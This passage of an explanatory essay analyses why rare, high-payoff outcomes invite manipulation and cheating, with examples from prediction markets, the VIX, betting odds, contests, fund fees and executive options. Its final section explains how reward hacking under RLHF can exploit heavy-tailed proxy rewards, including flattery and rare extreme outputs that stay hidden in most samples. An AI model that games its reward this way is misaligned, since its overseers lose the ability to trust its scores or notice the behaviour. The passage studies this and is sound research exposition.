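| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | $580 | $480 |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | $1,350 | $780 |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | $2,070 | $730 |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | $5,250 | $910 |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | $33,200 | $660 |

At every price, the underdog's chance of winning is 24 to 46 percentage points higher with a push. The underdog's odds are about 2.7 times higher in the first row and about 50 times higher in the last, so pushes are closer to adding a fixed number of percentage points than to multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. This makes long shots much better targets for a trader who stakes a fixed amount, but hardly better for one who buys a fixed number of contracts.

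The $33,200 is almost certainly too high. The last row includes favourites priced from 90 to 99.9 cents, and manipulators presumably concentrate on the ones they can beat. If the underdog cost 5 cents, the gain would be $5,840, and at 10 cents it would be $2,420. If the tamperer pays the middle price in every row, the gain still rises steadily from about $450 to $5,840. Dai and colleagues similarly note that an underdog bought for under ten cents would return several times its stake on average.

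However, manipulators don't seem to rush to buy cheap contracts at the end. Net order flow on Polymarket in the last ten seconds averaged about $2,800 in manipulated windows and $2,700 in normal ones. The suspected manipulators built up their positions steadily throughout the window, reaching about 8,800 contracts between them when the push was upwards. Some of them had probably bought at around 50 cents and pushed to rescue the bet after the price fell to 5 cents, so they hadn't chosen it for its long odds.

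For someone rescuing a bet, the gain from a push depends on how many contracts she already holds. On 8,800 contracts, the increases in the table are worth between about $2,100 and $4,000, with no clear advantage for long shots. If the gain is similar at every price and the push is easier when Bitcoin is near its starting price, she should push most often in windows where the odds are nearly even, as the order flow suggests. The public trading record includes the price of every purchase, so researchers could check how many of these contracts manipulators bought as long shots.

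### How much of this is manipulation?

Large orders also accompany real price moves. If bad news about Bitcoin arrives five seconds before the close, traders sell, the price falls and a favourite may lose. The scoring method would count that window as manipulated. Favourites would lose more often in high-scoring windows even if nobody had tampered, so the gap between 34% and 1% overstates the effect of manipulation.

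The later price movements only partly resolve this. In nearly even windows, about a quarter of the price move in the last ten seconds disappeared within the next ten. In the other windows about a tenth disappeared, and before the launch prices did not reverse this way. These reversals point to manipulation rather than news. But most of the average move lasted, and little more of it disappeared over the following twenty seconds, so many of the late orders may have been ordinary trading. After Polymarket switched to an averaged settlement price in August 2026, which made late pushes much less useful, 6.2% of windows still scored high enough to count as manipulated.

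The better evidence of manipulation is that order flow jumps most in windows when the Polymarket contract costs about 50 cents. There is no obvious reason to expect more Bitcoin news at those times. The case for manipulation is therefore strongest for even bets and weaker for the long shots that traders are supposed to tamper with most.

Dai and colleagues then label a wallet (an account on the blockchain) a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualify. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, who quote prices to buy and sell throughout the day, lost $0.6 million.

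This rule selects wallets that won. Among 243,000 wallets, some would make $2,000 in any chosen tenth of the windows by luck, and these lucky winners would also roughly break even elsewhere. So the contrast between $8.2 million and nothing is weaker evidence than it looks. Dai and colleagues show that the group remains profitable under twenty versions of the rule, with total profits between $4.1 million and $10 million, but every version selects winners. A fairer check would pick the wallets using half of the manipulated windows and measure their profits in the other half.

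The market makers' losses are more convincing, because Dai and colleagues identify market makers mainly by how they trade. They earned $215 in an average normal window and lost $381 in an average manipulated one. Other traders were beating them in those windows, either by manipulating the market or by getting news faster.

The $8.2 million also leaves out fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance. A 0.01% loss on a $1.7 million Bitcoin trade is $170. The suspected manipulators made about $5,100 per manipulated window on Polymarket, so they could afford to lose up to 0.3% on the Bitcoin. Binance's trade records don't name the traders, so nobody has matched any of the 821 wallets to a particular push.

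### Measurements that are cheap to move

The Paris temperature bets fit the simple claim much better. Heating a sensor with a hairdryer doesn't take $1.7 million, and it is no harder when the forecast is cool. The successful bets made about $34,000 in all, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). The French weather service based its complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as on the readings, which makes tampering more likely than unusual readings alone would.

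A shortage of sellers at such low prices probably limited the profit, even though total betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Cases like this also attract attention because the odds were long. If somebody had warmed the sensor by half a degree to win an even bet, she would only have doubled her money, and perhaps nobody would have checked the instrument. News stories will therefore overrepresent long shots, even if tamperers choose even bets just as often.

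Cheap contracts on unlikely events can also help a manipulator who isn't betting on those events. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 share index to move over the next 30 days. The Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates it from the prices of out-of-the-money S&P 500 options, which would pay nothing if they expired today. Once a month, VIX futures and options settle on a special value of the index. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) explains that an auction of S&P 500 options sets the prices used to calculate that value.

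Some of these options are very cheap. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike. With the S&P 500 at 2,500, a put with a strike of 1,250 pays only if the index loses more than half its value, so it may cost 5 cents. But the formula divides each option's price by the square of its strike, so an extra 5 cents on this put counts four times as much as it would on a put with a strike of 2,500.

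Suppose the VIX stands at 15, and a trader raises the prices of 30 puts with strikes between 900 and 1,625 from 5 cents to 10 cents each. The VIX rises by about 0.2 points. VIX futures pay $1,000 per point, so someone holding 5,000 of them gains about $1 million. Few people trade these puts, so a few orders may be enough to double their prices. The VIX formula stops including options once it reaches two strikes in a row that nobody has bid for, so one small bid can bring a whole group of options into the calculation.

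Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumps at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that the formula uses. The jumps are larger for options with more influence on the index, including those that can enter or leave the calculation abruptly. They considered whether traders were hedging or had agreed to trade when others would be around. To test these explanations, they compared puts with calls (rights to buy), looked at how many option contracts remained open around settlement, and examined a similar European contract that settles in a completely different way. The results fit neither explanation, and Griffin and Shams concluded that the pattern was consistent with manipulation.

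CAIA (2018), an association of investment analysts, reported that the exchange's chairman and president responded with an open letter in April 2018. The economists Atanu Saha, Burton Malkiel and Alex Rinaudo also disagreed. Their working paper, *The VIX Paper June 2018* (2018), says that many recent lawsuits cited Griffin and Shams. In the published version, Malkiel, Rinaudo and Saha (2018) built a statistical model that predicts the VIX from other market data. They found that these data explain its daily movements, and that settlement-day values look like the result of normal market forces.

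This reply would be persuasive against large distortions, but less so against a change of 0.2 points that lasts a few minutes, which a model's ordinary errors could easily hide. However, a jump in trading volume doesn't show who traded or whether they held VIX futures. Griffin and Shams have the better evidence that something unusual happens at settlement, but neither side shows how much money manipulators made.

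Even if Griffin and Shams are right, the VIX case only partly supports the claim that traders tamper most with long shots. A put that pays if the S&P 500 halves within a month is a long shot, but the manipulator doesn't need the crash to happen. She buys the puts because they are a cheap way to move the VIX, and she profits from VIX futures, which need not be long shots.

### Insiders and bookmakers' odds

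Bookmakers' odds may also provide evidence. If people who know or control results prefer long shots, bookmakers should protect themselves by offering less generous odds on those bets. They do, and economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, sorted bets on 84,230 football matches and 58,112 tennis matches into ten groups by their estimated chance of winning. In football, the least likely tenth of bets lost 17% of the money staked on average, while the most likely tenth lost 2%. The losses in tennis were 23% and 3%.

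In 1992 the economist Hyun Song Shin attributed the favorite-longshot bias to insiders who know which horse will win. Suppose bettors stake $10,000 on a race, $200 of it from insiders, and everyone else divides their money among the horses in proportion to each horse's true chance. If a horse with a 50% chance wins, insiders hold $200 of the $5,100 in winning bets, or about 4%. If a horse with a 1% chance wins, they hold $200 of $298, or about two thirds. Each extra dollar of payout on such a horse therefore goes mostly to insiders, so the bookmaker shortens the long shot's odds the most. In Shin's model, the average return per dollar on the 1% horse is about 59% of the return on the 50% horse.

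Whelan argues that disagreement among ordinary bettors explains the bias better. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half would back the favourite and half the long shot. If the bookmaker cuts the payouts on both teams by 10%, only 11% of bettors still want the favourite, but 33% want the long shot. Cutting the long shot's payout therefore loses the bookmaker fewer customers, so it can take a larger margin on the long shot even if there are no insiders.

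Whelan then adds insiders to this model and finds that they barely change the relative odds. When the favourite has a 60% chance of winning, fair odds would make the favourite's total payout per dollar 0.667 times the long shot's. Disagreement alone raises this ratio to 0.682, and insiders controlling 10% of the money raise it to 0.685. However, insiders make bookmaking less profitable. If they place 5% of bets, the bookmaker makes money only on matches where the favourite has more than an 85% chance, and if they placed a much larger share, it would stop taking bets.

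The two models differ mainly in how ordinary bettors respond to odds. In Shin's 1992 model, they bet on their chosen horse at any odds that leave them a profit if it wins, so the bookmaker can cut payouts without losing customers. Whelan considers this unrealistic and notes that betting away from racecourses doubled within a year after Britain abolished a tax on bettors in 2001.

Whelan's objection is convincing for ordinary matches, so poor odds on long shots are not good evidence of widespread match-fixing. The objection applies less clearly to extremely long odds. His main calculation assumes bettors' estimates range up to six percentage points either side of the truth, which is impossible for an outcome with a 1% chance because the lowest estimates would fall below zero. Shin's insiders would hold most of the winning bets on such outcomes.

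Insider trading also differs from tampering because an insider has to wait for the outcome to happen by itself. With a $1,000 stake at fair odds, someone who knows that a 1% outcome will happen gains $99,000, the same as someone who forces it. But that outcome happens only once in a hundred times, so before the insider learns the result, her chance to bet on it is worth $990 on average, compared with $500 for a 50% outcome. A tamperer who can force the result makes $99,000 on the 1% outcome and $1,000 on the 50% outcome. Tamperers therefore have a far stronger reason than insiders to look for long shots, and evidence about ordinary insiders probably understates how much tamperers prefer them.

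### When manipulation makes prices more accurate

Some economists worry little about manipulation in prediction markets. Dai and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning, and someone who wants her to look popular pushes the price to 50 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 50 cents and make 20 cents per contract on average. The chance to profit encourages more people to study the election and trade on what they learn. Their trades push the price back, and the extra research can leave it closer to the truth than it would have been without the manipulator.

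Dai and colleagues also mention laboratory markets in which other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Attempts to manipulate real markets have mostly moved prices only briefly. These findings all concern price manipulation, in which the manipulator loses money to better-informed traders.

Hanson and Oprea's argument fails when the manipulator can change the outcome. Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections pushes the price of a June release from 5 cents to 50 cents, and then approves the unfinished product. A trader who has studied the project knows it is far behind schedule, so she sells at 50 cents, expecting to make 45 cents per contract, but loses 50 cents instead. She lost money by trading on what she knew about the software, when the only useful information was what the engineer intended to do.

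The price might still turn out to be accurate. If everybody expects the engineer to force the release, the contract should trade close to $1, and the release will happen. But that price doesn't show whether the product is ready. Manipulation can also harm other markets. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may come from somebody holding Polymarket contracts, so they learn less from each order, and Bitcoin's closing price becomes a worse guide to its value.

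## Why do large top prizes and option-like pay invite gambling and cheating?

Suppose *n* equally good players each pay $100 to enter a contest, and the winner takes the whole pot. An honest player wins with probability 1/*n*, so she collects $100 on average, however many players enter. A player who can guarantee a win by cheating collects $100*n*, a gain of $100 with two players and $9,900 with 100. Someone who bets $100 in a prediction market at fair odds on an outcome with probability 1/*n*, and then forces that outcome, makes the same profit.

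The gain from a guaranteed win grows this fast only because the prize grows with the number of entrants. If a sponsor offers a fixed $10,000 prize, guaranteeing a win adds $5,000 to a contestant's expected winnings against one equally skilled rival and $9,900 against 99.

The gain from cheating also shrinks when others cheat. Suppose that in a field of 100, any cheater beats every honest player, and luck decides among the cheaters.

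| Rivals who cheat | Honest player expects | Cheat expects | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 1 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 9 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The gain from cheating never reaches zero, because an honest player has no chance against even one cheater. If all 100 players cheat, each expects $100, the same as if nobody did, but a player who stopped cheating would expect nothing.

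Now suppose cheating costs $1,000, perhaps in expected penalties. With 11 players or fewer, nobody gains by cheating. With 100 players about ten will cheat, and with 1,000 about 100 will. Larger contests therefore attract more cheats, but the share of players who cheat stays at about a tenth once the contest is large. Together the cheats lose about as much in penalties as they win from the pot, and the honest players pay to enter a contest they can't win.

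### Effort, luck and the prize gap

Employers run contests because prizes make people work. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, point out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills can't have tripled overnight. They explain the president's salary as a prize that motivates everybody who hopes to win it.

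In their model, each of two workers chooses how much to produce on average, and luck then raises or lowers the result. Producing more takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The worker with the higher output receives a prize *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂. Each worker increases her effort until

marginal cost of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0).

Here *g* is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck, and *g*(0) measures how often the contest is so close that a little extra output decides it. The incentive to work therefore depends on the gap between the prizes and on how much luck matters. For a given gap, the size of the prizes affects only whether people enter.

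For example, suppose two salespeople compete for a prize, and the winner earns $20,000 more than the loser. Luck gives each one's annual sales a standard deviation of $50,000. If luck is normally distributed, an extra $1,000 of sales raises the chance of winning by 0.56 percentage points, which is worth $113. If the standard deviation were $100,000, the same extra sales would be worth only $56.

A commission of 11.3% would give the salespeople the same incentive as the original contest. Lazear and Rosen prove that the best contest and the best commission lead to equally efficient effort if the workers care only about their average earnings. The contest has an advantage when ranking people is cheaper than measuring each person's output. The proof assumes that the workers are identical, don't collude and can't change how much luck affects their results. It also requires luck to matter enough,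 because otherwise the two workers in the model may not settle on a level of effort.

With more players, the incentive to work also depends on the tail of the distribution. The next table shows how much a player in the earlier contest with a $100 entry fee gains on average by improving her result by 0.01 units. It uses the same three distributions as the earlier analysis of thresholds, and again only comparisons down a column are meaningful.

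| Players | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (average 1) | Pareto (tail 1/*x*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| 10 | $1.54 | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| 100 | $2.51 | $1.00 | $0.26 |
| 1,000 | $3.24 | $1.00 | $0.08 |

As with thresholds, a small improvement is worth more at longer odds if luck is normally distributed, and less if it follows a Pareto distribution. Under either distribution, someone who can fake a win in a large field gains almost the whole pot. A large winner-take-all contest with heavy-tailed results can therefore discourage honest effort while making cheating more profitable.

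### Gambling instead of working

In a footnote, Lazear and Rosen say that letting workers choose their level of risk would not change the result for workers who care only about average earnings. But in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) finds that when contestants in his version of the model can choose both the average and the spread of their results, the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort.

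For example, suppose each of the two salespeople works hard enough to add $50,000 to her average sales, and avoiding that effort would be worth $2,800 to her. If one of them stops making this extra effort, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. She loses about $5,200 in expected prize money, which is more than the effort she saves is worth. But suppose she also stops visiting ordinary customers and chases a few enormous deals, which raises the standard deviation of her sales to $500,000. Her chance of winning is then 46%, although her average sales are $50,000 lower than her rival's. She now loses only about $800 in expected prize money and still avoids $2,800 worth of effort, so both she and her rival are tempted to do this.

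This assumes that contestants give up nothing by taking extra risk and that nobody punishes a terrible result more than an ordinary defeat. Hvide shows that an organiser can restore high effort and low risk by giving the top prize to the most moderate output. He suggests this may help explain workplace norms that seem to encourage mediocrity.

Long odds make gambling more attractive, even to someone who keeps working and doesn't tamper with the results. If two players have normally distributed results with the same average, extra risk leaves each with a 50% chance of winning. In a field of 100 such players, one who doubles the spread of her results raises her chance from 1% to about 11%. With a $10,000 pot, that adds about $1,000 to her expected winnings.

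Hedge funds, which usually charge a share of their profits, show a similar pattern. Compared with funds at the level where performance fees begin, funds below it tend to have more volatile returns and funds above it less volatile ones. But the tendency to take more risk after a bad half-year is clearest in funds with unusually low performance fees, so fees are probably not the whole explanation.

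### Prizes, field size and audits

In *Cheating in contests*, Gilpatric (2011) studies contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much to cheat. A simpler model, in which each contestant either cheats or doesn't, is enough to show how the prize, the field of contestants and the audits interact.

Suppose an organiser audits the winner with probability *a*, an audit always detects cheating, and a cheat who is caught loses the prize but pays no fine. If cheating raises her chance of finishing first from *p* to *q*, it pays when

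(1 − *a*)*q* > *p*.

The size of the prize doesn't affect this condition, because a larger prize increases what she can gain by cheating and what she can lose by disqualification in the same proportion. The condition depends on how many times cheating multiplies her chance of winning. To deter someone who can be sure of finishing first by cheating, the organiser needs an audit probability of at least 50% in a field of two and 99% in a field of 100.

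Smaller-scale cheating is easier to deter, but it still takes more audits when there are more rivals. Suppose a salesperson invents $10,000 of sales. Against one rival, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, and a 10% audit probability is enough to stop her. Against 99 rivals, her chance rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and stopping her takes an audit probability of 38%. Disqualification is a weak deterrent for long shots because they would probably have lost anyway.

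A fixed fine deters them better, but then the size of the prize matters, because the same fine deters less when there is more to win. The calculation also assumes that the other players are honest. If one of them is certain to finish first by cheating, an honest player loses nothing by risking disqualification.

*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* examines contests in which one player starts with an advantage. The leader has the stronger incentive to cheat when audits are rare, but the trailing player does when audits are common. The second result makes sense because a leader who cheats risks a prize she would probably have won honestly. If organisers audit often but not often enough to stop all cheating, those who still cheat may mostly be players who were unlikely to win honestly.

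In the same analysis, an organiser can deter all cheating more efficiently by basing audits on the players' starting positions or final ranks than by auditing everyone with equal probability. Linking the audits, so that checking one player makes checking the other more likely, also works better than choosing each player independently.

Tougher monitoring and smaller prizes may increase doping if athletes can use drugs as a substitute for training, according to a model in *Cheating in contests* (2016), which has the same title as Gilpatric's paper. If drugs and training make each other more effective, these measures always reduce honest training in the model.

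Organisers can also pay people for passing an audit. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested this in an online experiment. A small chance of a large reward was effective when combined with punishments, whereas small rewards had no effect or backfired. A large but unlikely reward can therefore encourage honesty if it depends on passing an audit, but anyone who could fool the auditor could collect it too.

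### Why an employer might reward rare results

Suppose working hard is as unpleasant to an employee as losing $1,000. Hard work raises her chance of a good year from 40% to 50% and her chance of an exceptional year from 1% to 3%. Her employer can't see how hard she works and can't fine her after a bad year.

An employer can have an honest reason to put a large reward on an unlikely outcome, because doing so can motivate effort at a lower average cost. A bonus for a good year has to be at least $10,000 to make the effort worthwhile, and it costs the employer $5,000 on average. A bonus for an exceptional year has to be $50,000, but it costs only $1,500 on average because an employee who doesn't work hard rarely gets it.

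The larger bonus also makes cheating much more tempting. With that bonus, the employee earns $500 on average from working hard, after the cost of her effort, and $50,000 from faking an exceptional year. With the bonus for a good year, she earns $4,000 from working hard and $10,000 from faking. An employer who considers only effort will choose the larger bonus, even though it gives the employee about eight times as much to gain from cheating instead of working hard.

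In 1990 the economist Robert Innes generalized this result to an investor and a manager who both care only about average returns. The manager has limited liability, so she can't lose more than she put in. If hard work makes better results proportionally more likely, the best contract pays her nothing when output is below a threshold and all of the output when it is above.

This contract makes it very profitable to fake a small amount near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $1 million and the manager has produced $999,000. She can secretly borrow $1,000, report $1 million, keep all of it and repay the loan. This is one reason to require that the investor's share never falls as the result improves.

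With that requirement, the best contract is debt. For example, the investor takes the first $800,000 and the manager takes everything above it. Adding $1,000 of borrowed money now raises her pay by at most $1,000, so she gains nothing. She could still profit by inventing sales if somebody else supplied the cash. She also still has a reason to gamble, because she keeps everything above $800,000 but loses nothing more when the result falls further below it. A call option pays off in the same way.

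### Hiding an unlikely disaster

A manager can also profit from an unlikely outcome by betting that it won't happen. Suppose an unskilled manager has $100 million of investors' money and sells insurance against a market crash that has a 10% chance each year. She sells $111.1 million of cover at the fair price of $11.1 million. If the crash comes, paying the claim takes the whole fund and the premium, and the investors lose everything. Otherwise the fund grows by about 11%.

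If safe investments earn nothing, the manager appears to beat them by 11% a year. Her chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With a fee of 20% of each year's profit, she expects to earn $2 million in the first year and $9.6 million over five years. The investors pay all her fees, and their $100 million shrinks to an average of $90.4 million.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that unskilled managers can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward superior investment performance. They can capture a sizeable part of the fees intended for skilled managers, even if investors delay payment, take back earlier bonuses after a loss or impose penalties. In one example, a manager who has to wait five years for her fees still has a 59% chance of collecting them.

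An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), considers fees with no penalty for poor performance. Under such fees, unskilled managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers.

Even a long perfect record doesn't reliably identify a skilled manager. Suppose one manager in ten has skill and reliably earns 11% extra, while the other nine sell insurance. After five years, only about 16% of the managers with perfect records are skilled. After 20 years, the share is still slightly less than half. Foster and Young show that no pay scheme can separate the two groups using returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks don't prevent the deception unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

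If the manager cared only about her average fee for one year, she would do better by betting on a long shot. At fair odds, a bet that wins with probability *p* turns $100 million into $100 million/*p*, so her average fee is $20 million × (1 − *p*). That comes to $2 million at *p* = 0.9, $10 million at 0.5 and $18 million at 0.1. But the bet at 0.1 ruins the fund nine times out of ten. Selling insurance usually gives her a steady record, which she can use to attract more money.

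Like the fund manager who switched to a volatile portfolio, she is closer to gambling than to tampering. But investors pay performance fees for skill, and she collects them by hiding the risk that produced the returns.

### Do stock options lead executives to misreport?

Executives' stock options are useful to study because public companies disclose them and regulators sometimes find false accounts. Suppose a chief executive holds 100,000 options to buy shares at $50, and the share price is equally likely to end the year at $40 or $60. The options are worth $500,000 on average. If she takes a risk that changes the possible prices to $20 and $80, they are worth $1.5 million on average. An executive with 100,000 ordinary shares has $5 million on average in both cases, and the extra risk will deter her if she is cautious.

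Kedia (2003), in *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, compared 224 firms that announced corrections to their accounts because of irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002 with firms of similar size in the same industries. Firms with large negative corrections had granted their top executives about 50% more options in the preceding five years than the comparison firms. The share of firms that had corrected their accounts was more than twice as high in the fifth with the largest option grants as in the fifth with the smallest.

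Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that misreporting was more likely when the value of a chief executive's options depended more strongly on the share price. They found no such relationship for shares, long-term incentive payments, or salary and bonuses. This suggests that the one-sided payoff of an option matters, since shares also reward an executive for raising the price.

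It is hard to tell whether the options cause the misreporting. Kedia notes that false profits can also let a firm grant more options, so the misreporting may come first. In her data, large grants were no more common at firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later charged, but executives at those firms had cashed in more than twice as many options as executives at the other firms that corrected their accounts.

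Executives who like risk may be more likely both to seek jobs that pay in options and to falsify accounts. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, tried to account for such differences by matching chief executives in similar circumstances whose pay and holdings gave them different incentives. In 4,559 matched pairs from 2001 to 2005, stronger incentives were not associated with more irregularities and, if anything, were associated with slightly fewer. Of ten earlier studies they reviewed, eight had found a positive relationship, but their findings differed on which kind of pay was responsible.

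Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They distinguish between delta, which measures how much an executive gains when the share price rises, and vega, which measures how much she gains when the price becomes more volatile. False accounts raise the share price for a while but risk a collapse. In research the paper cites, firms lost an average of 38% of their market value because of SEC enforcement actions. A high delta therefore encourages an executive to misreport by increasing her gain but also discourages her by increasing her risk, while a high vega only encourages her.

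They tested this with 20,445 annual observations of 2,446 firms from 1992 to 2009. The chance of a correction related to fraud or misreporting was three percentage points higher in the tenth of observations with the highest vega than in the tenth with the lowest, compared with an overall rate of 3%. The chance of an SEC enforcement action was two points higher, compared with an overall rate of 2%. Delta had almost no relationship with misreporting once they accounted for vega.

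These effects are large and don't seem to come only from differences between firms or people. Misreporting also became more likely when vega rose within the same firm, or under the same chief executive. When Armstrong and colleagues matched observations on 18 characteristics, the rate of corrections was 3% for those with high vega and 2% for the others. But boards don't assign options at random. They may grant more just as the firm enters a risky period, when executives would be more tempted to falsify the accounts anyway. The data on corrections and enforcement actions also include only the misreporting that somebody discovered.

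Discovery often comes too late to stop executives from profiting. Armstrong and colleagues find that misreporting went undetected for an average of 31.5 months. In the years with false accounts, top executives at these firms made twice as much from exercising options as those at other firms.

This is fairly good evidence that option-like pay encourages misreporting, but weaker evidence that long shots do. Firms grant about 95% of options at the current share price, so many have a reasonable chance of paying out. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to testing the claim about long shots. It found that chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings when they held more out-of-the-money options. But *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) found that false accounts became much more likely when the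 chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money options, which are already worth exercising, so executives may also falsify accounts to protect existing gains.

By contrast, Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy* that managers with higher vega made more accurate earnings forecasts. They treat accuracy as a sign that managers are revealing what they know. That is reasonable if the reported earnings are honest, but a manager can also make her forecast accurate by adjusting the reported earnings to match it.

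## Why can rare, extreme rewards dominate what an AI system learns?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy reward in the chatbot's training.

The reward model is most reliable on responses similar to those that people compared. If the chatbot starts writing very different responses, some may score highly without being good. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot departs from its base policy, meaning its behaviour before this training.

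### The cost of making an unlikely response common

The usual penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the base policy gives response *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the trained model gives it with probability π(*y*), then

KL = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose the base policy flatters the user in 1% of its responses. Raising this to 2%, and changing nothing else about how it writes, gives a KL divergence of 0.004. Raising it to 50% gives 1.6, and making the model flatter everyone gives 4.6. Training then tries to maximise

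average proxy reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 2, flattering everyone is better than not changing at all only if it adds more than 9.2 to the average reward.

Forcing an outcome with honest probability *p* incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/*p*), which is 0.7 for an even chance and 13.8 for a chance of one in a million. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, a tamperer could make more by forcing a long shot because the same logarithm determined the profit. Here the logarithm is a penalty, so if every successful hack earned the same reward, it would steer training away from the least likely ones.

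Rare responses can still dominate if their rewards are large enough to outweigh this cost. The cost grows with the natural logarithm of a response's rarity, so making a response a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9. Heavy-tailed rewards can outweigh it because they grow faster than this logarithm as responses become rarer.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward *U* as the sum of the response's true value *V* and an error *X*. The error can come from a hacked test or an accidental scoring mistake by the reward model, and the mathematics is the same for both.

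"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. If the true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero also keeps the average true value close to the base policy's. A model could therefore earn enormous rewards, incur almost no penalty and be no more useful than before training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

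The proof works by making very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*², as in the Pareto distribution used earlier. Pick a large *t* and raise the total probability of rewards above it to 10/*t*, keeping the relative likelihoods within each group the same. Each of these rewards is worth at least *t*, so together they add at least about 10 to the average. (They actually add about 20, because rewards above *t* average 2*t*.) The KL cost is approximately

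(10/*t*) × (ln(10*t*) − 1).

The logarithm grows much more slowly than *t*, so the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain stays the same. The last column of the table gives the penalty for the same change when the reward has an exponential distribution.

| Threshold *t* | Chance of exceeding it before (Pareto) | Chance after | KL cost (Pareto) | KL cost (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
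| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding *t* is e^(−*t*), so the logarithm grows as fast as *t* and the KL divergence stays at about 10. With a normal distribution, the same change at *t* = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed reward, limiting KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

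In the last row of the table, the trained model follows the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000. Someone who read a few thousand of its responses would probably notice nothing unusual.

This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, which some developers do by adjusting β.

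For example, suppose the allowance is 0.1 and the model can improve either its quality, which is normally distributed, or its chance of an extreme reward from the Pareto distribution. If it uses the whole allowance on quality, average quality rises by 0.45 standard deviations. If it instead produces rewards above one million in about one of every 210 responses, the average reward rises by about 9,400. Quality therefore has little effect on what a program learns when it maximises the sum of the two.

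### When errors have light tails

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true value. Suppose the error and the true value are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy for a given β raises the average of each by 1/β, with a KL divergence of 1/β². Each average therefore rises by 1 when β = 1 and by 10 when β = 0.1. At any β, half of the improvement in the proxy reward comes from the true value. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth would, but lowering β would still raise the true value.

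Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this reassuring result. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Their alarming result about heavy tails does not require independence.

They doubt that errors are independent in practice. They point to 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which training harder on a reward model eventually made responses worse. Independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause this. One possible explanation is that the features that produce large errors, such as padding or false confidence, also make responses worse.

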